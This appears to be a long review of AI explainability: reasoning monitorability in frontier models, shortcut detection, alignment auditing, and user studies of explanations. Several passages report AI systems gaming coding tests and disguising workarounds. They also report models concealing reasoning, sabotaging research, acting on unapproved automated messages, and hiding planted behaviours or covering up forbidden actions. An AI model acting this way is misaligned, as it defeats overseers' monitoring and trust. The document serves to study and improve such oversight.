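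Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in 2026 that their newest models could do more without writing out their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and gives it as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into monitoring activations directly. Activations can reveal things that a model leaves out of what it writes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 into text, they found signs that the model was treating some situations as tests without mentioning it.

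OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with reasoning switched off, Astra could complete many more tasks than earlier models, including some that required an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can handle without reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not plan to offer customers this setting, but a model that can complete tasks without written reasoning may also omit steps from the reasoning it does write.

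To measure how informative the reasoning is, OpenAI has a second model, called a monitor, read it and answer a question about what Astra did. In some tests, researchers add a hint or make a similar change, and the monitor judges whether it affected the answer. In others, the monitor identifies the steps Astra took to solve a problem, or judges whether its code got round the rules of the task. The score combines two rates:

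score = share of real cases detected × share of other cases correctly cleared.

A monitor that detects 80% of the affected answers and clears 90% of the rest scores 0.72, and one that flags every answer scores 0. This standard is more lenient than that of the earlier hint tests, because the reasoning does not have to mention the hint as long as the monitor can infer its influence.

Even so, Astra's reasoning scored lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length, most of the gap disappeared. A gap remained in two tests, one of which added a patient's opinion to health questions. Overall, the added material shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning seemed independent of that material. Turpin and colleagues had found the same thing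 in much weaker models.

Astra's final answers sometimes revealed more than its reasoning did. On the same health questions and on some science questions, they cited the added material more often than Sol's answers did. An investigator should therefore keep the answers and the record of actions as well as the reasoning. However, a monitor that saw all three still generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

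Wording also affected the results. On coding tasks that could not be completed honestly, Astra often described its workaround as an ordinary way to organise code, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a constraint. A reader would find Astra's version harder to recognise as cheating, though OpenAI does not treat the wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

A separate set of tests measured how well models could control their own reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one case, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly. OpenAI says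 it is fairly confident that training put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, and it is still looking for the cause of the increased control. Astra's ability to do tasks without reasoning increased as well.

The white-horse question needed only a remembered fact. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so the argument about hard tasks still holds for this model, but fewer tasks now count as hard. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing".

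OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, stresses that the evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to do so. This caveat applies to the control experiments and to tests in which Astra had to hide an act of sabotage, but not to the comparison with Sol on hints and coding tasks, where nobody gave the model a reason to hide anything. That comparison matters more for explanation data, because most people who read a model's reasoning are not dealing with a model that was told to deceive them.

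Reasoning still provides information that actions alone cannot. In simulated cybersecurity tests by UK AISI, Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Its actions alone would fit an honest misunderstanding, but in some cases Astra had identified the messages as automated in its reasoning, which makes a misunderstanding much less likely. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes tests in which Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, continued a piece of work that already contained small acts of sabotage against research. It kept up the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. In those cases its outputs were much more likely to be inconsistent with its reasoning, which could not have been seen from the outputs alone.

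### Putting computed explanations into prose

In a retelling, a language model puts into words an explanation that another method has already computed, which avoids the question of whether a model can report its own reasons. For the loan model, it might turn Shapley values of 30 for low income and 20 for a missed payment into "Your low income counted most against you, followed by your missed payment." The language model may swap the two, get a number wrong or add a reason that isn't in the original explanation.

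Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation*, built a system that turns counterfactuals into prose. A small language model receives the original record and the changed one, and writes three drafts. A second model compares the drafts and merges them into one account. Both models learned from the outputs of a larger model. The second model also fills in a form listing each feature's value before and after the change, which software checks against the true values.

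Two of the measures they propose can give very different impressions of the same system:

- average feature faithfulness = (features with both values right) / (all features in all narratives)
- perfect feature faithfulness = (narratives with every value right) / (all narratives).

Suppose each record has 14 features and the model gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, only 0.98¹⁴, or about 75%, of the narratives are free of errors. A lender that quoted the 98% would be sending about one applicant in four a narrative with at least one error. A third measure is whether the form gives the right decision before and after the change. A letter that reverses "approved" and "refused" is useless even if every other value is correct.

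The check covers only the form, so the prose can still get the change wrong when the form is correct, although Giorgi and colleagues assume that a model that fills in the form correctly has also understood the change. The check also cannot detect an invented cause. For example, a letter might add that people with low incomes tend to lose their jobs, which is not in the counterfactual and may have nothing to do with the model. Human ratings do not solve this problem. The study's questionnaire has five questions about whether the narrative is clear, coherent and easy to interpret, so a fluent letter with a wrong income could get full marks.

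Other systems use a second language model to grade the prose. In Explingo, which Giorgi and colleagues mention, one model writes a narrative from SHAP scores and another grades its accuracy, completeness and fluency. This checks the sentences themselves, but the grader can also make mistakes, and may make some of the same ones as the writing model. Extracting every number from the finished text and comparing it with the source is a safer way to check the numbers.

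A lender may not need a language model to write a short refusal letter. A fixed template takes its numbers directly from the calculation, so no rewriting step can change them. A language model is more useful when people want to ask follow-up questions, as they can with TalkToModel, a dialogue system that Giorgi and colleagues also describe. If an applicant asks what would happen with a higher income, the software should rerun the loan model to get the answer instead of relying on the language model to produce one.

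## What engineers find with explanation data

Engineers mostly use explanation data to look for faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. A common fault is a shortcut, where the model relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but has no real connection to the task. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), test data often contain the same shortcut as the training data, so a model can score well and still fail in use.

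### From an odd map to a repaired model

A typical debugging job has five steps:

1. Notice an explanation that makes no sense for the task.
2. Check whether it recurs across many inputs.
3. Add, remove or alter the suspected cue and see whether the output changes.
4. Repair the training data or the model.
5. Retest on data in which the cue is missing or no longer predicts the answer.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, a classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's tag. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. Relevance propagation highlighted the tag, which was more common in the horse pictures than in the others. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse.

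In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found a similar fault in networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative X-rays often came from different sources, so anything that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis. Importance maps highlighted cues outside the lungs, such as text markers near the edge of the image, and the networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

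In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a translucent watermark on 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures, then trained networks to tell the animals apart. On test pictures with the same pattern, the networks had an AUROC of 0.92 for ranking dogs above cats. The AUROC fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

An engineer who ran only the first test would have picked the faulty network. Networks trained with the watermark on half of the images in each class scored 0.89 on both tests, while those trained without watermarks scored 0.85 and 0.87. So if a watermark will still appear when the network is in use, it's better to balance it across the classes than to remove it from the training images.

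### Sorting thousands of maps

Checking whether a fault recurs can mean looking through thousands of maps. One method, SpRAy, groups similar maps automatically, so the maps for pictures that the model classified by a tag in the corner may end up in their own group. An engineer then has to look at only a few maps from each group.

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, instead compare each map with an area that a person has marked as relevant. If G is the marked area and S the area highlighted by the map, the three scores are

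overall overlap = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

share of the marked area highlighted = |G ∩ S| / |G|

share of the highlights inside the marked area = |G ∩ S| / |S|.

Suppose a runway covers 40 cells of a grid, and the map highlights 50 cells, 20 of them on the runway. The scores are 20/70 = 0.29, 20/40 = 0.5 and 20/50 = 0.4. Combining the scores with whether the output was right gives eight patterns:

| What the map highlights | Output right | Output wrong |
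|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same area as the person marked | Human aligned: a trailer truck, recognised from the whole truck | Confuser: a moped, labelled "motor scooter" |
| Only part of the marked area | Sufficient subset: a tractor, recognised from its tyre | Insufficient subset: a shopping cart with two dogs in it, labelled "whippet" |
| Mostly other things | Sufficient context: a snowmobile, recognised from a helmet | Distractor: a moped in front of a church, labelled "church" |
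| The marked area and its surroundings | Context dependent: a streetcar, recognised partly from the tracks | Context confusion: a trailer truck beside a field, labelled "harvester" |

Correct outputs in the "sufficient context" group deserve particular attention because an accuracy test counts them as successes. Boggust and colleagues spent 30 minutes with a dermatologist going through the patterns for a model that classified skin lesions as cancerous or benign. In many pictures in the "sufficient context" group, the model had apparently relied on artefacts that appeared only in the benign images. The dermatologist tolerated a few such cases but, after seeing how many there were, said "I would discard the model."

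Highlights outside the marked area are not always a fault. The dermatologist was interested in the "context dependent" cases because cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge of a lesion.

In a second session, a machine-learning researcher examined a model that rated beer reviews. The researcher quickly saw that the model sometimes rated a beer's appearance from the word "beautiful" alone. The researcher also found reviews with incomplete or incorrect annotations that an earlier manual analysis had missed. These two sessions had no comparison group, so they don't show how much faster or more accurate the tool makes engineers in general. The tool also needs someone to mark the relevant area in every example, and any errors in the maps carry over into its results.

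Newer tools are designed to avoid the marking. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides each image into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between models across a dataset. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace an error to particular regions of particular training images. They report that this exposed shortcuts, based on small patches, that ordinary importance maps missed.

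### Cues that stand out without affecting the model much

Clark and colleagues also used their watermark to re-examine the evidence from the horse classifier. They tested five attribution methods, including relevance propagation with the 2019 settings, and measured how much importance each map gave to the watermarked area compared with the rest of the picture. If the maps reflect what the networks learned, the area should score much higher for networks that had learned to associate the watermark with dogs.

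The scores were about as high for the other networks. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the scores, while how watermarks were distributed in the training data explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector.

Some of this importance may be real, because the networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when watermarks appeared, so the watermarks were affecting their outputs. But the networks trained with balanced watermarks performed equally well with and without them, and their maps still highlighted the watermark. The car picture is therefore much stronger evidence about the horse classifier than the map is.

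Methods based on concepts can fail in other ways. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained classifiers with a planted shortcut at four rates. As a classifier's accuracy on clean pictures falls, it should rely less on real concepts, and the scores for those concepts should fall too. But on photographs of faces, one method, which approximates the classifier with a formula based on named concepts, tended to give higher scores when clean accuracy was lower. The correlation between its average score and clean accuracy was −0.84, and the classifier whose clean accuracy had collapsed received the highest scores. On a second dataset the correlation was −0.28, which could be due to chance.

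### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

In most of these examples, someone could recognise the cue once it was highlighted. A harder test is whether explanations can alert an engineer who doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three cues in training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For example, they added the tag "MGH" to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

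To confirm that each model used its cue, they added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. A model counted as faulty if this changed its output to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if the rate was below 10% for every cue and class. They then compared maps from the two kinds of model on a measure of visual similarity where 1 means identical.

When an X-ray contained the tag, the faulty model's maps were fairly similar to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81 for four gradient-based methods. But the normal model's maps also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an engineer could easily conclude that a model relied on the tag when it had ignored it. All four methods did poorly at showing that a model relied on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur.

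An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without it. On those X-rays, three of the methods produced different maps for the faulty and normal models, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39. But the engineer would normally have only one model to look at, and nothing in its maps would indicate a tag that wasn't in the images.

The concept test TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms than the maps. It did not detect the blur. Comparing its scores for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal the faulty model, so an engineer has to think of the right concept to test for.

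Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned some participants about possible false cues. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Smoothed gradient map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
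| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the maps and TCAV scores made people less willing to recommend the faulty model, but only enough to leave them undecided. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it. Only about half the participants had trained a model before, so professional engineers might do better.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It argues that explanations can contain information about an unknown cue, though often in a form that people don't notice. If so, software that compares many explanations may find faults that a person looking at them one by one would miss.

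Maps are also limited when the cue is spread across the image, because they show where a model is sensitive but not which property of that area matters. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that when the important regions of different classes looked alike, maps gave people no useful information about a classifier, however faithful they were. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner. A map highlighting the bone would look reassuring even if the model was responding to the scanner's effect on the image.

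Engineers can also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists look for problems in a dataset and model, then surveyed 197 more. The participants used SHAP and a readable model that adds up one curve per feature. They often trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some used the tools to explain away suspicious results. The readable model did not prevent these mistakes, so a team also needs to check that its engineers can interpret the charts correctly.

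### Searching language models for hidden behaviour

A language model may behave badly only in certain situations and deny it when asked. To test whether auditors can find such behaviour, researchers train it into a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which four teams investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this aim. Three of them discovered the aim. People cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* uses an AI agent as the auditor.

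Researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or criticising proposed AI regulation. An auditing agent could chat with a model and use one additional tool, then made ten guesses about the behaviour. With chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, another language model wrote many varied passages for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0% without using any internal data.

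Tools that used the models' internals helped less. Their value depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models:

- On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had simpler training against confessing, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.
- On models with stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 points.

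One model opposed AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs on this model. With a sparse autoencoder, which listed active features connected with regulation and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. An activation oracle raised this to 14, but two tools that used only outputs reached 15.

The agent also did not always ask the right question when it had internal evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

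The agent had ten guesses, which inflates these success rates. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the test could not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a normal one. Rosu and Wang (2026) encountered this problem in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained a language model to conduct audits. With their first two scoring systems, the auditor learned to fabricate alarming findings or to report conclusions it had not established. The training had to include models without planted behaviours to keep false accusations rare.

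Other results support the use of internal data more strongly. Anthropic tested natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motivation made it put chocolate in every recipe and ask for tips. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with this tool beat the alternatives, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. According to the website Noqta, the agents identified the motivation only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the alternatives.

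The same tool affected how much Anthropic could conclude from its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. According to Noqta, the model showed unwritten signs of treating the situation as a test in about 16% of destructive coding tasks and 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. An auditor reading only the outputs could not have seen these signs. Good behaviour in the tests may therefore be weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

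In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined models with hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Because fine-tuning mostly reused functions the neurons already had, an auditor could look for the changed neurons and read what they respond to and what they add to the output. Shone and Dunlap used this to build audits that find the trained behaviour from the weights. Such audits could be especially useful for finding a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, since an auditor may never type the trigger. However, the comparison needs the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

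Researchers studied models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who tested only the outputs could see low accuracy and think that the knowledge was gone.

### What to record for a later investigation

An investigation after an incident concerns one particular output, and it may be impossible to reproduce the situation that led to it. Under EASA's EXP-08 and EXP-09, a system should therefore record the data needed to explain its behaviour afterwards, in time order and in a form that investigators can retrieve. A useful record lets them work out several things:

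| Recorded data | What investigators can work out |
|---|---|
| The exact input and model version | Importance maps, activations and the effect of changing the input |
| The output and its confidence | Whether a rerun gives the same result, and whether confidence matched accuracy in earlier cases |
| Monitoring results | Whether the system had detected unfamiliar input or another problem, and when |
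| The user's interactions | What the system displayed, and whether the user acknowledged a warning or overrode the output |

Storing the input and the model is usually better than storing a finished importance map, because investigators can compute other explanations later. For a runway detector that processes ten colour images a second, each 224 pixels square, an hour of uncompressed input takes about 5.4 gigabytes. Storing every activation could take much more space, but investigators can recompute them by running the same model on the same input. The recorder should save each image after any resizing or other processing, since even small differences could change the output. If the system also uses earlier images, the recorder has to save those too.

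Some explanations cannot be reproduced from the model and its input alone. An investigator who wants to reproduce the feature scores for the refused loan applicant also needs the reference input, because a different reference can move low income from first to second in the ranking. A lender that keeps only the model and the application could not show which scores it used to write the refusal letter.

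For a language model, the record should include its instructions, the whole conversation, the results of any tools it used and the text it generated, including its reasoning. Investigators with access to the weights can then run the model over this text and recover the activations that produced each word, even if the model generated its words partly at random. The developer also has to keep each version of the model after replacing it.

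Lindsey reports that Anthropic has put more effort into such investigations after incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of the situation led to the action. With a complete record, they can test possible causes directly. Suppose a model deletes a file after receiving an automated message. Investigators can restart it many times from the moment before the deletion, with and without the message. If it deletes the file in 18 of 20 runs with the message and 2 of 20 without it, the message probably contributed.

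## What end users do with explanations

A doctor or pilot has to decide whether to act on a model's output, usually without knowing whether it is right. An explanation is worth showing them if it helps them make better decisions than they would with the output alone and reject more of the wrong outputs. Higher average accuracy doesn't prove that they reject more wrong outputs, because people can become more accurate just by agreeing more often with a model that is usually right.

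Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Anyone who rejects a wrong output then ends up with the right answer. The figures below are invented:

| What people see | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 70 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 78 |
| Output with a persuasive explanation | 78 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 80 |
| Output with an informative explanation | 76 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 90 |

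With the persuasive explanation, people make two more correct decisions but catch only two of the model's 20 errors instead of eight. They would have made just as many correct decisions by copying every output.

Users might rate both explanations equally for satisfaction and trust, so ratings cannot replace this test. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the model's predictions the same, and measuring error detection, time and workload. Such studies are rare in some fields. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a review of 37 studies that applied explainable AI to skin-cancer images, only three of which measured any effect on people's performance or confidence.

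### Importance maps and guessing ages

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people online to guess ages from photographs of faces. Some saw only the photograph, some also saw a model's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an importance map. The map was one of three kinds: one made from the model itself using integrated gradients, one from a faulty model whose training photographs had backgrounds that gave away the person's age, or a random patch near the edge of the picture. The predictions always came from the same good model, so the experiment isolated the effect of the map.

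| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and the model's own map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and the faulty model's map | 8.5 |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 |
| Range covering the model's top three ages | 8.0 |

The predictions helped, but adding a map made no statistically significant difference. The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

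With the bad maps, participants' guesses also stayed about as close to the model's predictions as they had without a map, even when the predictions were inaccurate. Participants rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations were, giving the model's own maps 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71. One participant noticed that the model seemed poor at recognising faces but accepted its predictions because the ages sounded mostly right.

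The range of ages was a simple way to show uncertainty, with a wider range meaning a less certain model. It was the only one of the three best displays that did no significant harm when people tended to be accurate and the model was not. However, the differences between the three were too small to show that any one was better.

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's errors. Some of their 280 participants predicted whether a model would correctly answer a question about a picture, and the others predicted its exact answer. In the first task, people with no practice were right 62.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for always predicting success. Those who first had 50 practice cases with immediate feedback scored 13.1 percentage points higher. In the second task,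 the same kind of practice raised accuracy from 21.3% to 51.1%. People learned the model's tendencies, such as answering "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed.

Grad-CAM maps, attention maps and a bar chart of the model's five highest confidence scores made no detectable difference, with or without practice. The chart probably contained too little information. A classifier trained on those five scores predicted the model's errors with only 61.4% accuracy, while one trained on the probabilities of all 1,000 possible answers reached 81%.

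Other well-known experiments had similar results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people advice from a model about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further and made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's formula were better at predicting its outputs but worse at correcting its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. So even a readable model needs a display that draws attention to unusual cases.

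In the third experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Sjoding and colleagues gave some clinicians a deliberately biased model. The model made their diagnoses less accurate, even when it came with importance maps.

### Four displays compared

A larger comparison suggests that some explanations do change decisions, though often by making people defer to the model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images and one of four displays. The researchers chose the images so that the model was always right about ten and wrong about two. The table shows how much the model's help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points:

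| Display | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Importance map (Grad-CAM) | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Importance maps had about the same effect as a confidence figure, which fits the results on guessing ages. Written reasons helped people most when the model was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. They gave the best average because the model was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, written reasons would do worse than the confidence figure once fewer than about 58% of outputs were right.

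Even with help, participants were right only 75.8% of the time on average, while the model alone classified 83.3% of the images correctly. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles. Fewer false alarms spare people some worry, but missing a melanoma is a much more serious error, so a developer should report the two kinds of error separately.

The displays with the largest effects also presented one-sided evidence. The similar images all had the same label as the prediction, so users could not see close matches with a different diagnosis. A second model, GPT-4V, received the prediction and wrote the reasons for it. In one case, the classifier wrongly predicted melanoma, and GPT-4V described an unusual but harmless mole in terms of the standard warning signs.

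An explanation can help people judge an output only if it tends to look different when the output is wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and 90% of its right outputs come with a convincing explanation. If 90% of its wrong outputs also come with one, an output with a convincing explanation is still 80% likely to be right. If only 30% of its wrong outputs do, that likelihood rises to 92%.

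Fewer studies have directly compared examples with feature scores. In the house-price study described earlier, similar cases beat a linear formula only when the software adjusted them step by step, so how a display uses examples may matter more than whether it uses them.

### When the user is a doctor

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs with no list of options. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the prediction alone raised accuracy by 25.8 percentage points and the prediction with written reasons raised it by 17.7. The difference between the two gains was not statistically significant, so the result gives no evidence that the reasons helped and does not show that they did harm.

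Wrong advice did not reduce the doctors' accuracy as it had the public's. But the doctors' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could not have fallen by 21 points, as the public's did. Stronger evidence that experience helps comes from medical students, who did the same task. They deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the doctors did, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department.

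According to DHInsights, written reasons also made doctors better at judging when their own answers were right, but they made the public's confidence a poorer match for their accuracy when the model was wrong. An experienced doctor can check the reasons against medical knowledge and the image, while someone without that knowledge may treat the reasons themselves as evidence for the diagnosis.

Explanations in doctors' own terms have produced somewhat better results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), the software named the features it had detected in a lesion and marked where they were. Compared with a conventional AI system, this significantly increased clinicians' trust and their confidence in their diagnoses, but not their accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that the clinicians diagnosed the same lesions first alone,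 then with the prediction, and finally with explanations. By then they had looked at each lesion twice, which could account for some of the extra confidence.

A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), did find that 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma significantly more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone (P = 0.013). The gain did not depend on their experience. This is good evidence that explanations can sometimes help specialists, but the average gain could come from accepting more correct outputs, rejecting more wrong ones, or both. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* limits its conclusion to correct advice, and a doctor with a real patient cannot know in advance whether the advice is correct.

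The findings are therefore less uniform once the newer trials are included. Explanations can improve average accuracy for the public and some specialists, but they may also lead people without the relevant expertise to catch fewer errors.

### Reducing over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting outputs one should have rejected. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people in the skin study who deferred most to the model were also the least accurate without it. This creates a problem for designers because less experienced users may also need explanations most. A senior nurse interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff because they were still learning.

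One remedy is to make people decide before they see the model's output. Xu and colleagues found that when the model was wrong, both doctors and the public did worse if they saw its output first than if they decided first. According to Columbia DBMI, doctors deferred especially strongly when they saw written reasons first. The researchers suggest having users state their own hypothesis before the system points out other conditions to consider.

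Asking people to answer before they see the model's prediction takes extra time, because every case requires two decisions, and it is impractical in a cockpit emergency. People may also cling to a wrong first answer when the model is right. The extra step may not improve their final answers either. Chu and colleagues had one group guess each person's age before seeing the prediction, and their final guesses were off by 8.5 years on average, compared with 8.4 for people who saw the prediction immediately.

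Another remedy is to show an explanation only when the user asks for it, which spares busy users text they do not need. But a clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study in HIV care, would probably open the explanation only when the model's risk estimate conflicted with the clinician's own impression. If the clinician and the model made the same mistake, nothing would prompt the clinician to look. A system should therefore display warnings about unfamiliar input automatically, even if it shows explanations only on request.

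Practice with feedback is promising because it teaches people when a model fails. The practice cases need known answers and enough of the model's errors for users to see a pattern. Users may also need new practice after an update, since the updated model can have different weaknesses. In the experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the 50 cases took only part of a session that averaged about 10 or 24 minutes, depending on the task. Practice with a medical model that makes rarer errors would probably take many more cases.

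*Beyond AI advice* favours the more radical option of combining independent judgements from a person and a model instead of showing the person the model's advice. The model then can't sway the person, but its output also can't help them notice something they missed.

### What people prefer

Doctors and patients may want different kinds of explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study that used clinical scenarios with doctors and stand-ins for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual explanations.

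A causal explanation might be "Your blood pressure raised your estimated risk of a stroke", and a counterfactual one "With normal blood pressure, your estimated risk would have been low." The second may appeal to patients because it suggests a goal, though it does not show that lowering their blood pressure would reduce their actual risk by that amount. Counterfactuals lose this advantage when the person can't change anything. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of automated homes and offices, included a scene like this, in which the two kinds of explanation differed only in wording.

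In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their normal work, while the AI experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance figures. A developer who designs the display without consulting clinicians may therefore provide information they do not need.

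These findings can help a developer decide what to try first, but they do not show which explanations lead to better decisions. The skin study is a reason for caution, because fluent text increased confidence in wrong answers.

### Choosing what to show and when

EASA's objectives for operational explainability cover many of the same choices. The right-hand column of the table applies the experimental results to each objective:

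| Attribute | What EASA asks for | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (EXP-11) | The user perceives the explanation correctly and can use it in their task | Give each colour and symbol one meaning, and test whether users can state it |
| Relevant (EXP-12) | The user can judge whether a decision or action is appropriate | Prefer information that differs between right and wrong outputs, such as calibrated confidence |
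| Right level of detail (EXP-13, EXP-14) | The detail suits the task, situation, expertise and trust; users can adjust it where the system allows this | Start with one line in urgent situations and let users expand it later |
| Timely (EXP-15) | The timing suits the urgency, the user's needs and the effect on the operation | Give a warning before an action that needs a response; save longer reasons for afterwards |
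| Available on request (EXP-16) | The user can get an explanation or more detail when needed | Keep the reasons one step away, but never hide a safety warning there |

Relevance comes closest of these to testing whether users can reject wrong outputs. For a recommended diversion, EASA's examples of relevant information would include the goal, the conditions the system considered and the source of its weather data. Otherwise, two pilots using different weather sources could disagree without knowing why.

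In EASA's example on timing, a system that can lower an aircraft's landing gear should inform the crew beforehand, because the change affects how the aircraft performs. In an urgent situation, a full explanation may not help the crew until afterwards. They have to rely partly on what they learned in training, which EASA calls "latent explainability". Under EXP-18, training and instructions should also include procedures for responding to warnings about unfamiliar input or low confidence.

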